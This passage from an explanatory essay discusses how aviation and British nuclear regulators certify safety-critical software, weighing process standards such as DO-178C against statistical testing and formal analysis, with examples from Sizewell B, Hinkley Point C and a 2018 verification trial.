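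Civil aviation still sets no failure rates for software. DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the standard, treats reliability models as untrustworthy, as the 1992 edition did. Developers must instead meet objectives for requirements, reviews, tests and coverage, including MC/DC at the strictest level. DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests, although developers must still run tests on the target computer. A project can therefore use proof to reduce testing, but it can't use 46,000 failure-free random tests to drop an objective, since the standard has no provision for such a figure.

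The European regulator, EASA, and the American FAA disagree about whether good development alone is enough protection against one mistake disabling all the flight controls. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA has refused to rely on it and has favoured dissimilar software without making it compulsory. They point out that this position rested on a draft that EASA never formally issued.

British nuclear practice comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, though not in a formula. ONR requires both "production excellence", meaning that the supplier followed the nuclear standards, and independent confidence building on the finished product, which can include statistical testing. Kuball describes how EDF applies the same approach to bought-in devices. EDF first assesses the manufacturer's process against techniques like those in the IEC 61508 tables, then EDF or its agent tests the device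 for its intended use.

Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament in 1991 that inspectors would not consent to operating the plant's protection software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectors eventually accepted a claim of 10⁻³ instead of the original 10⁻⁴, based on the quality of the development, extensive static analysis and a stronger claim for the hard-wired backup. The 5,000 simulated demands came after licensing, so they confirmed a decision the regulator had already made.

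In the worst-case calculation, if an assessor had given the software a 30% chance of having no fault, 5,000 clean tests would have brought the expected failure probability down to about 10⁻⁴, the original requirement. A 30% chance may be too generous for a program of about 100,000 lines, some of which the analysis tools could not handle. The result also would not have satisfied ONR's guidance, which calls for a bound with 95 to 99% confidence instead of an average.

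ONR's *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* records a proposal to run 5,000 tests on the real protection equipment for the French-designed reactor at Hinkley Point C, and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as research. If no test failed, the two runs would support claims at 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ respectively. The longer run would be just enough to justify the strictest claim that ONR allows for one computer-based system, but only if the simulator behaves like the real equipment. Testing was under way by 2020.

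Bishop and colleagues point out that, in the Sizewell B decision, nobody stated how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. A study group chaired by Littlewood discussed a rule that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, like the existing British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the confidence rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

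### Do the prescribed practices work?

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the US National Research Council, strongly criticised such standards. Some certification schemes require more burdensome processes for higher integrity levels, and imply that following the strictest ones gives confidence in a failure rate below one per billion hours. "Such claims have no scientific basis", the committee wrote. It accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the link too weak to serve as evidence about a particular program, since even the best organisations can produce seriously flawed software.

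The committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties they claim, and to what level, and to support each claim with evidence about the product itself. It called testing indispensable, even for software with a mathematical proof, because tests run the whole system and can expose a wrong assumption in the proof. For the highest levels of dependability, it expected analysis to provide confidence at lower cost than testing. This was a judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the billion hours of testing that those levels can require.

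Daniels and Tudor do not mention the committee, but they make the obvious reply that nearly 30 years of airline service show that following DO-178 has been enough. That record supports the package as a whole but does not establish the 10⁻⁹ failure rate for any single program, so the committee's narrower criticism still holds.

The computer scientist Tony Hoare suggested why ordinary practice might do better than its test results can prove. The committee reports his view that tests are valuable mainly because they reveal weaknesses in the methods and skills of the people who wrote the code. A good team responds to a failed test by correcting its own working methods, which can prevent many other faults. If he is right, the number of passed tests understates what testing has contributed. But the benefit depends on how the team responds, which a standard can't easily prescribe.

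Trials could measure what each practice contributes, though few exist. Daniels and Tudor describe a blind trial from 2018 by a manufacturing research group at Warwick University, which used six functions from real automotive software with 48 planted errors. Three people worked separately, one by human review, one with a commercial checking tool and one with a formal tool from Tudor's company. All three found all 48 errors, and the formal tool also exposed one that nobody had planted. The formal tool was 60 to 80% faster, and in one case it cut the work from 52 hours to 10. The size of the time saving is uncertain because only three people did the checking and one of the tool's sellers reported the results. Since every method found every planted error, the trial is better evidence about speed than about which method leaves the software safer.
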